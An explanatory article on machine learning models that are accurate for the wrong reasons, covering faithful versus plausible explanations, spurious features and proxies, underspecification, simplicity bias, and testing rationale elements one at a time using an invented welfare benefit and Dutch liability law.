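# Correct Rationales, Robustness and Fairness in Machine Learning Models

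## What does it mean for a model to be right for the wrong reasons?

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It takes an input, such as a photograph or an application form, and returns an output, such as a label or a decision. People usually judge a model by how often its output is correct, which doesn't show how the model reached that output. A model is right for the wrong reasons when its output is correct but is based on features of the input that have no proper bearing on the answer.

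Li, Ma and Peng (2024) open *Beyond Accuracy* with an example of a model being right for the wrong reasons. They use CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to check whether a picture contains a red traffic light. The answer is yes, which is correct, but a map of the parts of the picture that support the answer highlights some red balloons. If the map is accurate, a picture with red balloons and a green light could well get the same answer.

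### Right and wrong outputs, right and wrong rationales

A model's rationale is the way its outputs depend on its input. Output and rationale can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives worked examples from ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all since superseded) for both the finished grid and the rule in words. They then sorted the rules by hand according to whether each one captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended.

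In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a line of colours. o3 gave the intended rule, which was to return the middle element of the list, and got the right colour. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often and return the one with the second-smallest code number. This also gave the right colour, but only by luck, because the code numbers are arbitrary labels. In another puzzle, the task is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size and then by colour code, and removed the first two. This fitted the examples by coincidence but produced a wrong grid. Models also sometimes stated the intended rule but failed to draw the result, mostly when they received the grids as images. With images, they had trouble even reading the size of the grid.

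Multiplying out the rates that Beger and colleagues report for o3, with a medium reasoning budget and access to Python, gives these shares of all puzzles:

| Output and stated rule | Grids given as text | Grids given as images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output, intended rule | 55.0% | 20.4% |
| Correct output, unintended or incorrect rule | 20.6% | 8.8% |
| Wrong output, intended rule | 2.3% | 19.5% |
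| Wrong output, unintended or incorrect rule | 21.5% | 45.4% |
| Wrong output, rule missing or unclear | 0.6% | 5.8% |

Accuracy can overstate or understate how often a model finds the intended rule. With text, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for only about 57%; with images, it got 29.2% right and stated the intended rule for 40.0%. About 27% of its correct text outputs came with an unintended or incorrect rule, against about 7% for human solvers. The comparison with humans is imperfect because the people worked from pictures, and nearly a fifth of the rules behind their correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those answers raises the 7% to about 9%. The models' rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran a smaller set of test cases three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time in only a little over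 half the cases, so the table shows a tendency rather than a fixed strategy for each puzzle.

Solving one grid correctly is weak evidence that a model has learned the rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of the same type, each with ten test grids. The most accurate model solved 63.5% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. This gap doesn't directly measure how often models learned the wrong rule, because a model that has the right rule but makes a mistake on one grid in ten would also fail to solve all ten.

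Li and colleagues call a correct output backed by a correct rationale a double-correct prediction. Their example of a wrong output with a right rationale seems harder to defend than their balloon example. They asked GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, whether the door of a truck's cab was open. It answered no, explaining that the door lined up with the cab, with no gap or change in shadow. A sensible person would check the same things, but the door was open, so the part about the missing gap is probably false, and "plausible" describes the rationale better than "correct".

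### Three things called "rationale"

Part of the trouble with the truck example is that researchers use "rationale" for the dependence inside the model, for an explanation of the output, and for the human reason used as a standard of comparison. The dependence is a fact about which changes to the input would change the model's output. An explanation may come from a researcher's tool, like the map over the balloons, or from the model itself as text, like the remark about the door.

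*Beyond Accuracy* formally defines rationales in human terms, as the notions and relations that lead to recognising a category, such as ear shape and fur colour for a breed of dog. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, similarly define a rationale as the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, for instance the rule applied. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), on models that handle both text and images, instead evaluates a written rationale, counting it as valid if the image supports it and it agrees with the decision. Under this definition, a "valid rationale" for a wrong prediction is a well-grounded case for the wrong answer, which is quite different from knowing the rule but making a mistake in the output grid.

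From here on, "rationale" by itself means the dependence inside the model. A model's explanation in words is its "stated rationale", and the human reason is the "standard". A correct rationale is a dependence that matches a named standard.

The mathematical condition that Li and colleagues set for a double-correct prediction shows how the three fit together. Besides a low prediction error, they require that

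g(x, r; f) = V(x, r) for every human reason r that belongs to the category.

Here x is the image and f the model. V(x, r) marks the pixels where the evidence for r lies, and g(x, r; f) marks the pixels to which an explanation tool traces r in the model. The condition compares an extracted explanation with a human standard, so it constrains the dependence inside f only as far as g measures that dependence accurately. V is also hard to obtain, since somebody would have to mark the pixels for thousands of reasons, so Li and colleagues use a training method that does not need it.

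### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether g can be trusted depends on whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. The map over the balloons is implausible, but if it is faithful, it is what someone checking CLIP needs to see. The remark about the truck door is plausible, but the example doesn't show whether it is faithful.

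Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case involves a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has no hint that the forecast may rest on something the law forbids.

Reading an explanation carefully does not help much in judging whether it is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility, or how convincing the explanation seems. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would reveal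 nothing about how the model works. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also treats a common score for explanations, the similarity between a model's highlights and those of human annotators, as a measure of plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that an explanation can be strictly faithful, since it approximates the model and so loses information. They want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

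The distinction matters more now that language models produce fluent reasons on request. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on these models has put too much weight on plausibility. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) measures an example of this gap by testing how much each step of a stated rationale contributed to the prediction while a small language model was being fine-tuned to detect misinformation. In correct rationales, an average of 42.85% of the steps contributed negatively, and most steps contributed close to nothing. Although this result covers only one task and one small model, it shows that good reasons can accompany a correct output while contributing little to it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on accidental patterns,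 and measuring faithfulness remains an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions.

The ConceptARC results depend on stated rules, so they have this problem too. Beger and colleagues found that in over 90% of the cases they checked, the grid matched the one the stated rule would produce. This is reassuring but not proof, because several rules can produce the same grid.

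### Core and spurious features, protected attributes and proxies

Steging and colleagues test neural networks on an invented welfare benefit that is simple enough to illustrate the remaining terms. The benefit covers the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. Claimants must be at least 60 if they are women or 65 if they are men, have paid four of the last five contributions, not be absent from the UK, and have less than £3,000 in capital. They must also live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles from it if the spouse is an out-patient.

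Suppose an agency trains a model on past decisions under this rule. Age, contributions and capital are core features because the standard in use, here the rule, makes them relevant to the label (eligible or not). Suppose also that most of the eligible people in the files happened to apply on paper and most of the others online. Applying on paper is then a spurious feature, because it correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of the rule. If the agency later abolishes paper forms, the new data will differ from the training data, which is called a distribution shift, and a model that relied on the paper form will start rejecting people who qualify.

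Sex is a protected attribute, meaning that law or ethics restricts its use in decisions. The title "Mrs" on the form is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. The contribution record is a core feature, and it may also be a proxy if the women in the files more often left paid work to raise children. These categories can overlap because "core" and "spurious" concern what bears on the label, while "protected" and "proxy" concern what a decision-maker may use or might find out. Sex itself is both core and protected under this rule. A model that ignored it would misapply the rule, which treats a woman of 62 and a man of 62 differently.

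A model is robust if it stays accurate when the data shift in ways its users care about. It is fair if it does not wrongly disadvantage people because of a protected attribute.

### Correct by what standard?

It was easy to call the paper form spurious because there was a rule to consult. A legal rule is the most convenient standard because one can write it out and check a model against each condition. In one experiment by Steging and colleagues, networks scored 99.79% on ordinary cases of the invented benefit but 63.24% on cases that depended on pension age alone. But a legal rule only establishes what the law requires, and someone who objects to different pension ages for women and men will not be satisfied by a model that has learned them perfectly.

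Where no rule defines a correct rationale, experts can judge it. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, had physicians review GPT-4V's reasoning on 207 image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, about the same as physicians who answered without looking anything up (77.8%). The reviewers found flaws in the stated rationales for 35.5% of its correct answers, most often in the description of the image. In one case, the model correctly chose malignant syphilis but missed that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease. The reviewers judged only the written rationales, which may not show what the answers depended on. Their judgements also varied. Two physicians reviewing the same cases agreed only moderately to substantially,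 and across specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws.

Causal structure seems a more objective standard, but the causes are seldom known, and useful features are not always causes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) separates causal cues from spurious ones. For a model that recognises cars, the body of the car is a causal cue and the highway behind it is spurious. But a shadow on a chest X-ray is an effect of pneumonia, not a cause, and a doctor should certainly look at it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon drives both, so neither causes the other, but brightness could still be a fair guide to the tide.

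Human annotation is the easiest standard to apply at scale. People mark the passages that justify an answer, and researchers check whether the model selected the same ones. *Why do you think that?* (2020) uses these marks to measure whether a model is right for the right reasons, and reports failure on 92.9% of MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions. That figure includes both wrong answers and right answers with the wrong sentences. The check is also coarse, since a model can select the right sentence but rely on a single word in it.

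In practice, machine learning researchers rarely state their standard for calling a reason wrong. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on spurious correlations and recorded why researchers objected to the correlations. The most common objection, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Others were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it did harm (28%) or that a human would not use it (18%). Some papers included several of these objections. Only 4% defined "spurious" causally, as statisticians do.

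One complaint can apply when another doesn't. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia detection model that had picked up on a metal token that technicians place on the patient before taking the X-ray. The token's position differs between hospitals, and so does the rate of pneumonia. If the model is used only at those hospitals, and their habits and patients stay the same, the token's position will keep predicting pneumonia. The complaint about new data then doesn't apply, but a physician would still say the model is using the wrong reason.

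## Why can a highly accurate model rely on the wrong features?

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The developer then measures its accuracy on new examples from the same source. Neither step checks the model's rationale. If a spurious feature correlates strongly with the label in the data, a model that uses only that feature can do well at both steps.

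### Different rules with the same score

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would sort these pictures correctly, based on shape, on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or on location. The network learned to use location, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random when the researchers changed the layout. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended rule, though most people would assume it was.

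Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on the training data and on new data from the same distribution, but fails on data that differ systematically. A model's design partly determines which shortcuts it can learn. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used location here.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the more general problem. Training looks for a model f with a low expected error,

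R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is the input, Y the label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong output, averaged over the distribution that supplied the training data. Training is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same R(f). Some of them may have a correct rationale, but a developer who looks only at R(f) can't tell which.

A simulated epidemic is a simple example. In the early stages, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives the same growth as a β of 0.4 per day with a D of 5 days, so early case counts can't distinguish between the two. In the simulation, settings that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

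D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets things like the network's starting weights. On ordinary test images, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

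Another of their experiments concerns gender, a protected attribute. They produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random seeds, and trained them to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then used sentences that mentioned someone identified by profession and another person, with wording that made clear which one the pronoun referred to. They measured how far changing the pronoun's gender shifted each model's answer, and compared this with the share of women in the profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models and was almost unrelated to accuracy. A model could therefore do this task well without relying heavily on gender stereotypes, but the accuracy score did not help identify such a model.

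### When the spurious feature is the better predictor

In those experiments, a model with a better rationale would have scored just as well. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, where the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use a spurious feature. They cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors drew around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the rest of the image doesn't show, so the ink could add information. But if the model is meant to help with the diagnosis, it will be used before doctors have marked the lesions.

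Suppose two labels are equally common, and a core feature indicates the right label in 90% of cases while a spurious feature does so in 95%. Suppose also that, for a given label, the two features make errors independently. The most accurate way to combine them is to add their log-odds, which are ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20 for the core feature and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for the spurious one. The spurious feature outweighs the core feature whenever they disagree, so the most accurate rule always gives the spurious feature's answer. The core feature affects only how confident the rule should be, which is 99.4% when the features agree and 68% when they don't.

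| Core feature | Spurious feature | Share of cases | Rule that follows the spurious feature | Rule that follows the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% | Right | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 9.5% | Right | Wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 4.5% | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5% | Wrong | Wrong |

The rule that follows the spurious feature is right 95% of the time overall, but it is wrong whenever that feature disagrees with the label. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is therefore 0%. The core-only rule is right 90% of the time, both overall and in that subgroup. If the spurious feature comes to agree with the label only half the time, the first rule's accuracy drops to 50%, while the core-only rule's stays at 90%. The core-only rule is more accurate whenever the spurious feature agrees with the label less than 90% of the time.

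More training data of the same kind would not help, because the rule is already the best one for that distribution. Better core evidence would help, such as a second core feature that is also right 90% of the time and errs independently of the others. When the two core features agree, their combined log-odds of 4.39 outweigh the spurious feature's 2.94. With both core features, the best rule is right 98.1% of the time overall and 81% of the time when the spurious feature is wrong.

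D'Amour and colleagues argue that in many perception tasks, the core features are enough to identify the label with high certainty. A bird's body usually shows what kind of bird it is, whatever the background. In such tasks, a highly accurate rule based on core features exists, but training may not find it.

### Why training favours features that are easy to learn

One reason is that training procedures tend towards some solutions more than others. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a linear model and a spurious feature that adds no information. The target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

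Many sets of weights fit this example perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training produces the set with the smallest sum of squares, because earlier work found that gradient descent, the standard training method, leads to such solutions. Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁, and the sum of squares is 4. With s, it can put a weight of 1 on each of z₁ and s, which lowers the sum to 2. The model therefore uses s although z₁ and z₂ fully determine the answer. On new cases, s adds αz₂ where the correct term is 2z₂, while the model without s ignores z₂. Using s reduces the error if α is between 0 and 4 and increases it if α is outside that range, but the training example contains no information about α.

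Neural networks also have a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions before or instead of complex ones. This often helps, since a simple rule is less likely to fit the training sample by chance. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how far the bias goes in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each of their inputs contained 50 features. One was simple but noisy, and a single cut-off on it gave the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 determined the label perfectly, but only through a pattern of seven alternating bands.

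The networks scored about 94% to 95% on test data. When the researchers randomised the simple feature, accuracy fell to about 50%, but randomising the 49 complex features made no difference. Networks of the same sizes reached 100% when the simple feature was absent, so the networks had enough capacity and data to learn the complex features. They relied on the simple feature alone even though it was the worse predictor, unlike the spurious feature in the 90%/95% calculation, which was favoured because it was the better predictor.

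Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the usual training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The training scores seem to fit this explanation. They ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, so the networks had probably memorised most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong, without learning the bands. But the experiment used artificial data, and features in real photographs or documents are rarely so easy to separate. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had demonstrated extreme simplicity bias on partly artificial datasets because they lacked a general definition of a "feature".

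Simplicity bias can also make a model less fair when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that this bias can do harm even with balanced data, solely because one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

### Does more data help?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to work out when more data will lead a network to switch features. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, with a total cost of

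L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. With few examples, L(p) dominates and a simple model needs the fewest bits in total. As N grows, accuracy matters more. If a model based on the core feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than one based on a shortcut, but saves 0.1 bits per example, it needs fewer bits in total once there are more than 10,000 examples.

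The same reasoning implies that more data can make a model less robust. Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5. The digit's shape was the core feature. In one set-up, the digit's colour was a simpler but less reliable cue, and the networks switched from colour to shape as the training set grew. In the other, the images carried small watermarks that predicted the label better than shape did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. Networks with a moderate amount of data relied on shape, and those with more data switched to the watermarks. Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

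The effect of more data therefore depends on which feature predicts better. More data helps if the core feature predicts better but is harder to learn. If the spurious feature predicts better, as in the 90%/95% example, more data either changes nothing or makes the model rely more on the spurious feature. The theory simplifies real learning, however, by assuming that each candidate model uses a separate set of features. The networks shifted gradually and used a mixture of features around the switching point.

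Training can also create spurious correlations of its own, so cleaning the data doesn't always solve the problem. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which one network selects part of a text and another predicts the label from that part alone. In one example, the system correctly judged that a review was positive about a beer's appearance, but the selected text was a full stop, which has nothing to do with the beer. If the first network selects full stops more often in positive reviews, the second can learn to treat them as a sign of a positive review, and further training reinforces the association.

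### Larger and pretrained models

Most of these experiments used small networks or models that are now old, so it is less certain how far the results apply to today's large models. Developers usually pretrain these models on a very large general dataset before adapting them to particular tasks, which could help. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex core features easier to learn later, because the model has already learned much of the structure those features depend on. But they trained all their networks from scratch, so they did not test this.

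D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger pretrained image model, with mixed results. Its accuracy on the pixelated images averaged 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the smaller model. But versions that differed only in how the researchers had started the final stage of training still varied much more in accuracy on some distorted images than on ordinary ones. In the BERT experiment, models from the same pretraining run tended to rely on gender to a similar degree. A model adapted from a pretrained one may therefore keep some of the pretrained model's rationale.

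Recent work gives little reason to expect that size alone removes simplicity bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that larger models have an additional simplicity bias, which helps prevent overfitting. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines versions of CLIP and describes the bias as generally useful but capable of producing shortcuts. It also notes that researchers had mostly measured the bias in simple models, and that differences between large models can be subtle.

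Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) argues that this objective gives the same training signal to a model that has learned which things go together as to one that has learned what causes what. This seems right when both models would predict the same text, but training text also includes reports of experiments and corrections of causal mistakes, which might favour the causal model. The argument therefore shows only that the objective doesn't guarantee a causal rationale, and language models may still learn one.

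### Unstable and stable correlations

New data can expose a spurious feature whose correlation with the label is unstable. For example, Geirhos and colleagues note that the pneumonia model that relied on hospitals' metal tokens did well on scans from the original hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones.

A proxy for a protected attribute may have a much more stable correlation with the label. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon developed using past hiring decisions. The tool favoured men, and removing applicants' names would not have solved the problem, because the model could infer gender from details such as the names of all-women colleges. (The past decisions may themselves have been biased, which is a separate problem.)

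Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay a loan. An applicant's repayment history gives the right answer 90% of the time, and their postcode, which is a proxy for ethnicity, gives it 95% of the time. Real postcodes are far less informative, but when a model combines many features, even a weak proxy can change the prediction in borderline cases. By the same arithmetic as before, the most accurate rule follows the postcode. If the link between postcode and repayment holds, that rule will still be right 95% of the time next year, and it will beat the rule based on repayment history on every new test. It isn't a shortcut by Geirhos and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't fail on the new data, so the objection to it has to come from law or ethics.

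Breaking down the accuracy by postcode doesn't expose the problem either. If there are two areas, the postcode rule is right 95% of the time in both. But it approves everyone in one area and nobody in the other, including the 5% of applicants there who would have repaid. A regulator would notice such different approval rates, but they don't prove that the model used the postcode. The rule based only on repayment history would approve 86% of applicants in one area and 14% in the other, because repayment history also varies with postcode. Finding out whether the model uses the postcode requires comparing its decisions on applications that differ only in postcode.

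## How can a rationale be tested one element at a time?

The approach of changing only the postcode needs a small adjustment to work for a rule with several conditions. A tester builds cases that meet all the other conditions and varies the remaining one, so that it alone decides the right answer. A model that often gets these cases wrong hasn't learned that condition, however accurate it is elsewhere. Each condition is a rationale element, a part of the correct rationale that a tester can check separately.

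### An invented benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, used this approach to test whether neural networks trained on legal decisions also learn the reasons for them. He needed a known rationale to compare with what the networks learned, and a real area of law that nobody fully understands would not have provided one. He therefore invented the hospital-visit benefit that Steging and colleagues later adopted, and wrote a program to generate the decisions.

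A claimant must meet all six conditions. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* ranks them by how hard they should be to learn. From easiest to hardest, they concern marriage to the patient, absence from the UK, capital, contributions, pension age and distance from the hospital. The last two are harder because they combine facts. Pension age depends on sex, and the 50-mile distance limit works in opposite directions for in-patients and out-patients. You cannot predict eligibility from distance alone, since living 20 miles away helps one claimant and rules out another.

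Bench-Capon gave each case 64 inputs, made up of the 12 facts that the conditions use and 52 irrelevant numbers. Half of the 2,400 training cases were eligible. The other 1,200 consisted of 200 cases designed to fail each condition, with random values for the remaining facts. He trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers of units between the input and the output). The networks classified 98.75% to 99.25% of new cases correctly.

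He then varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100 while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. The networks with one and two hidden layers awarded the benefit at almost any age, even to young children. The three-layer network's output depended on age and sex, but the ages at which it began awarding the benefit were far too low and differed by 15 years between women and men instead of five. None of the networks took distance into account. The three-layer network had the least bad rationale but the lowest accuracy.

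### Why four conditions are enough for 98.95%

The networks could ignore two conditions because most ineligible claimants failed several at once. Suppose a network checks k of the six conditions and treats the others as met. It correctly refuses the 200 cases designed to fail each condition it checks. That leaves 200(6 − k) cases designed to fail a condition it ignores. Bench-Capon assumed that random values fail any given condition half the time, so each of these cases passes all k checks with probability 1/2^k. The network therefore wrongly approves

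200(6 − k) / 2^k

cases. For k = 4, this is 400/16 = 25 errors in 2,400 cases, or an accuracy of about 98.95%.

A harder test uses ineligible cases that fail exactly one condition and meet the other five. A network that ignores a condition then approves every case that fails it. The same reasoning gives these expected scores:

| Conditions checked | Ordinary test cases | Ineligible cases fail exactly one condition |
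|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

On the harder test, Bench-Capon's networks scored between 72.25% and 76.67%. These scores are closer to the figure for three conditions than to the figure for four, so the networks had probably learned some of the easier conditions only partly.

Assuming that each condition fails half the time understates the problem. In the version of the data that Steging and colleagues generated, random values fail the contributions condition about 81% of the time and the capital condition about 70% of the time. A claimant who is too young or lives at the wrong distance therefore passes the four easier conditions by chance only 1.4% of the time. A network that checked only those four conditions would score about 99.8%.

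### The three-step method

Steging and colleagues turned Bench-Capon's check into a general method. The tester first measures the model's accuracy on ordinary cases and continues only if it is high enough for the task. The tester then chooses one element of the rationale and uses expert knowledge to build a dedicated test set in which only that element decides the label. Finally, the tester measures the model's accuracy on this set and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Steging and colleagues compare this to unit testing, where programmers check one component of a program at a time. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works for any kind of model.

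They first repeated the 1993 experiment with modern software. They again used networks with one to three hidden layers, and ran everything 50 times with newly generated data. To check that the original networks had not simply lacked data, they also trained on 50,000 cases. The dedicated set for the age condition contained 40,000 cases, covering both sexes and ages in steps of five years. The set for the distance condition was the same size. The average scores for the networks with one hidden layer were:

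| Training data | Ordinary cases | Ineligible cases fail exactly one condition | Age set | Distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 2,400 tailored cases | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 tailored cases | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

With 50,000 ordinary training cases, all three network sizes scored about 99.8% on ordinary cases but only 60% to 65% on the age set. A model that checked only the four easier conditions would get almost exactly the same score on ordinary cases. The age-set scores are not much better than the 57.5% a model would get by refusing everyone, since that is the share of claimants in the set who are ineligible. The networks probably approved too many people instead. If the one-layer networks approved everyone who was old enough,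 their score of 60% means they refused only about 31% of those who were too young.

### Tailored training data

The "tailored" rows show results for training sets in which each ineligible case failed exactly one condition. Such cases force the network to learn every condition, because only the failed condition shows that a case is ineligible. On both dedicated sets, training on 2,400 tailored cases worked much better than training on 50,000 ordinary ones, although adding more ordinary cases did help a little.

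Bench-Capon had already tried this, with less success. His retrained networks started payments at 45 for women and 50 for men, instead of 60 and 65, so the gap between the sexes was right but both ages were 15 years too low. They also switched at 40 miles instead of 50. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. In the later experiment, the networks trained on 50,000 tailored cases switched at the correct ages.

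The models with the better rationale were slightly less accurate on ordinary cases. For the one-layer networks, accuracy fell from 99.80% to 99.64%. In a 2022 talk, *Responsible AI*, Steging reports a larger drop, from 99.79% to 98.03%, while accuracy on the age set rose from 63.24% to 97.66%. A developer who compared these models only on ordinary cases would choose the one with the worse rationale.

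Steging and colleagues also created a simpler version of the benefit that depended only on age and distance, with no irrelevant inputs. Networks trained on ordinary cases then scored over 99% on age and about 98% on distance, so they could represent both conditions. In the full version, the other four conditions accounted for nearly all the refusals, so learning these two could improve accuracy very little. Removing the 52 irrelevant inputs may also have helped, although Bench-Capon found that they made little difference.

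Other learning methods have missed conditions too. According to Steging and colleagues' survey of earlier work on the benefit, one program that learned explicit rules was highly accurate but left out the contributions condition. Another did much better after an expert explained six cases it had got wrong, and its only remaining flaw was a slightly inaccurate distance limit. Like tailored cases, the expert's explanations were meant to direct the program to the conditions it was missing.

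### How fine should the test be?

A network can score highly on a dedicated set even if it has learned the wrong rule. The age set contains 40 combinations of age and sex. A network that ignored sex and treated everyone as eligible from 60 would misclassify only 60-year-old men, one of the 40 combinations, and score 97.5%. A network that treated women as eligible from 45 and men from 50, as Bench-Capon's retrained networks did, would misclassify six combinations and score 85%.

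The scores of around 98% therefore don't show that the networks had learned the difference between women and men. Steging and colleagues found better evidence by plotting the average output against age, which showed the switch at 60 for women and 65 for men. A tester who cared mainly about that difference could test it as a separate element, using only claimants aged 60 to 64. On that set, a network that ignored sex would do no better than guessing.

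### A test on real law

The benefit is fictional, so Steging and colleagues also used two articles of the Dutch civil code on when a person must repair damage. There must be damage, the person must have caused it by an unlawful act, and any statutory duty they violated must have been meant to prevent damage of that kind. The act must also be imputable to them, meaning that it was their fault or that law or common opinion makes them answerable for it. Ten yes-or-no facts describe each case, which gives 1,024 possible cases. The person must repair the damage in 112 of them.

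Steging and colleagues trained networks on 500 cases, half of them with a duty to repair. These covered about 35% of the possible cases. Average accuracy on ordinary test cases was 98.2% to 99.0%, depending on the number of layers. On the dedicated set for imputability, it was 91.2% to 94.4%. A network that always answered "yes" would score 87.5% on that set, because the act is imputable in 112 of its 128 cases. Only the other 16 cases, where the act is not imputable, test whether a network has learned the condition.

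The published figures for the 16 non-imputable cases are inconsistent. The networks with three hidden layers reportedly had an average output of 0.875 on these cases, where the correct output is 0. Steging and colleagues take this to mean that the networks got 87.5% of them wrong. That would be 14 errors, so their accuracy on the whole set could be at most 114/128, or 89.1%. But their reported accuracy is 91.45%, which allows an average of at most about 11 errors, or 68% of the non-imputable cases.

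Treating 0.875 as a degree of confidence instead of a share of errors doesn't resolve this, because the average would be only 0.84 even if the wrong outputs were all 1 and the right ones were all just under the cut-off of 0.5. The share of imputable cases in the set is also 0.875, so the figure may be a copying error.

Steging's talk reports a more suitable measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient. It compares a model's yes-or-no answers with the correct ones, and is 1 if they always match and around 0 if the answers carry no information. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't give a high score to a model that always gives the more common answer. The reported value of 0.26 doesn't exactly match the other figures either. Fourteen errors among the non-imputable cases would give 0.33, and 11 would give 0.53.

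The conclusion that the networks had learned imputability badly holds whichever figure is right. Even the best networks, with 94.4% accuracy, would have got about 45% of the non-imputable cases wrong if all their errors were there. Each such error would mean ordering someone to pay for damage they are not answerable for.

A network that ignored imputability completely would still score about 99.1% on ordinary cases. Only 16 of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair fail on imputability alone, so a training set of 500 contains about four of them.

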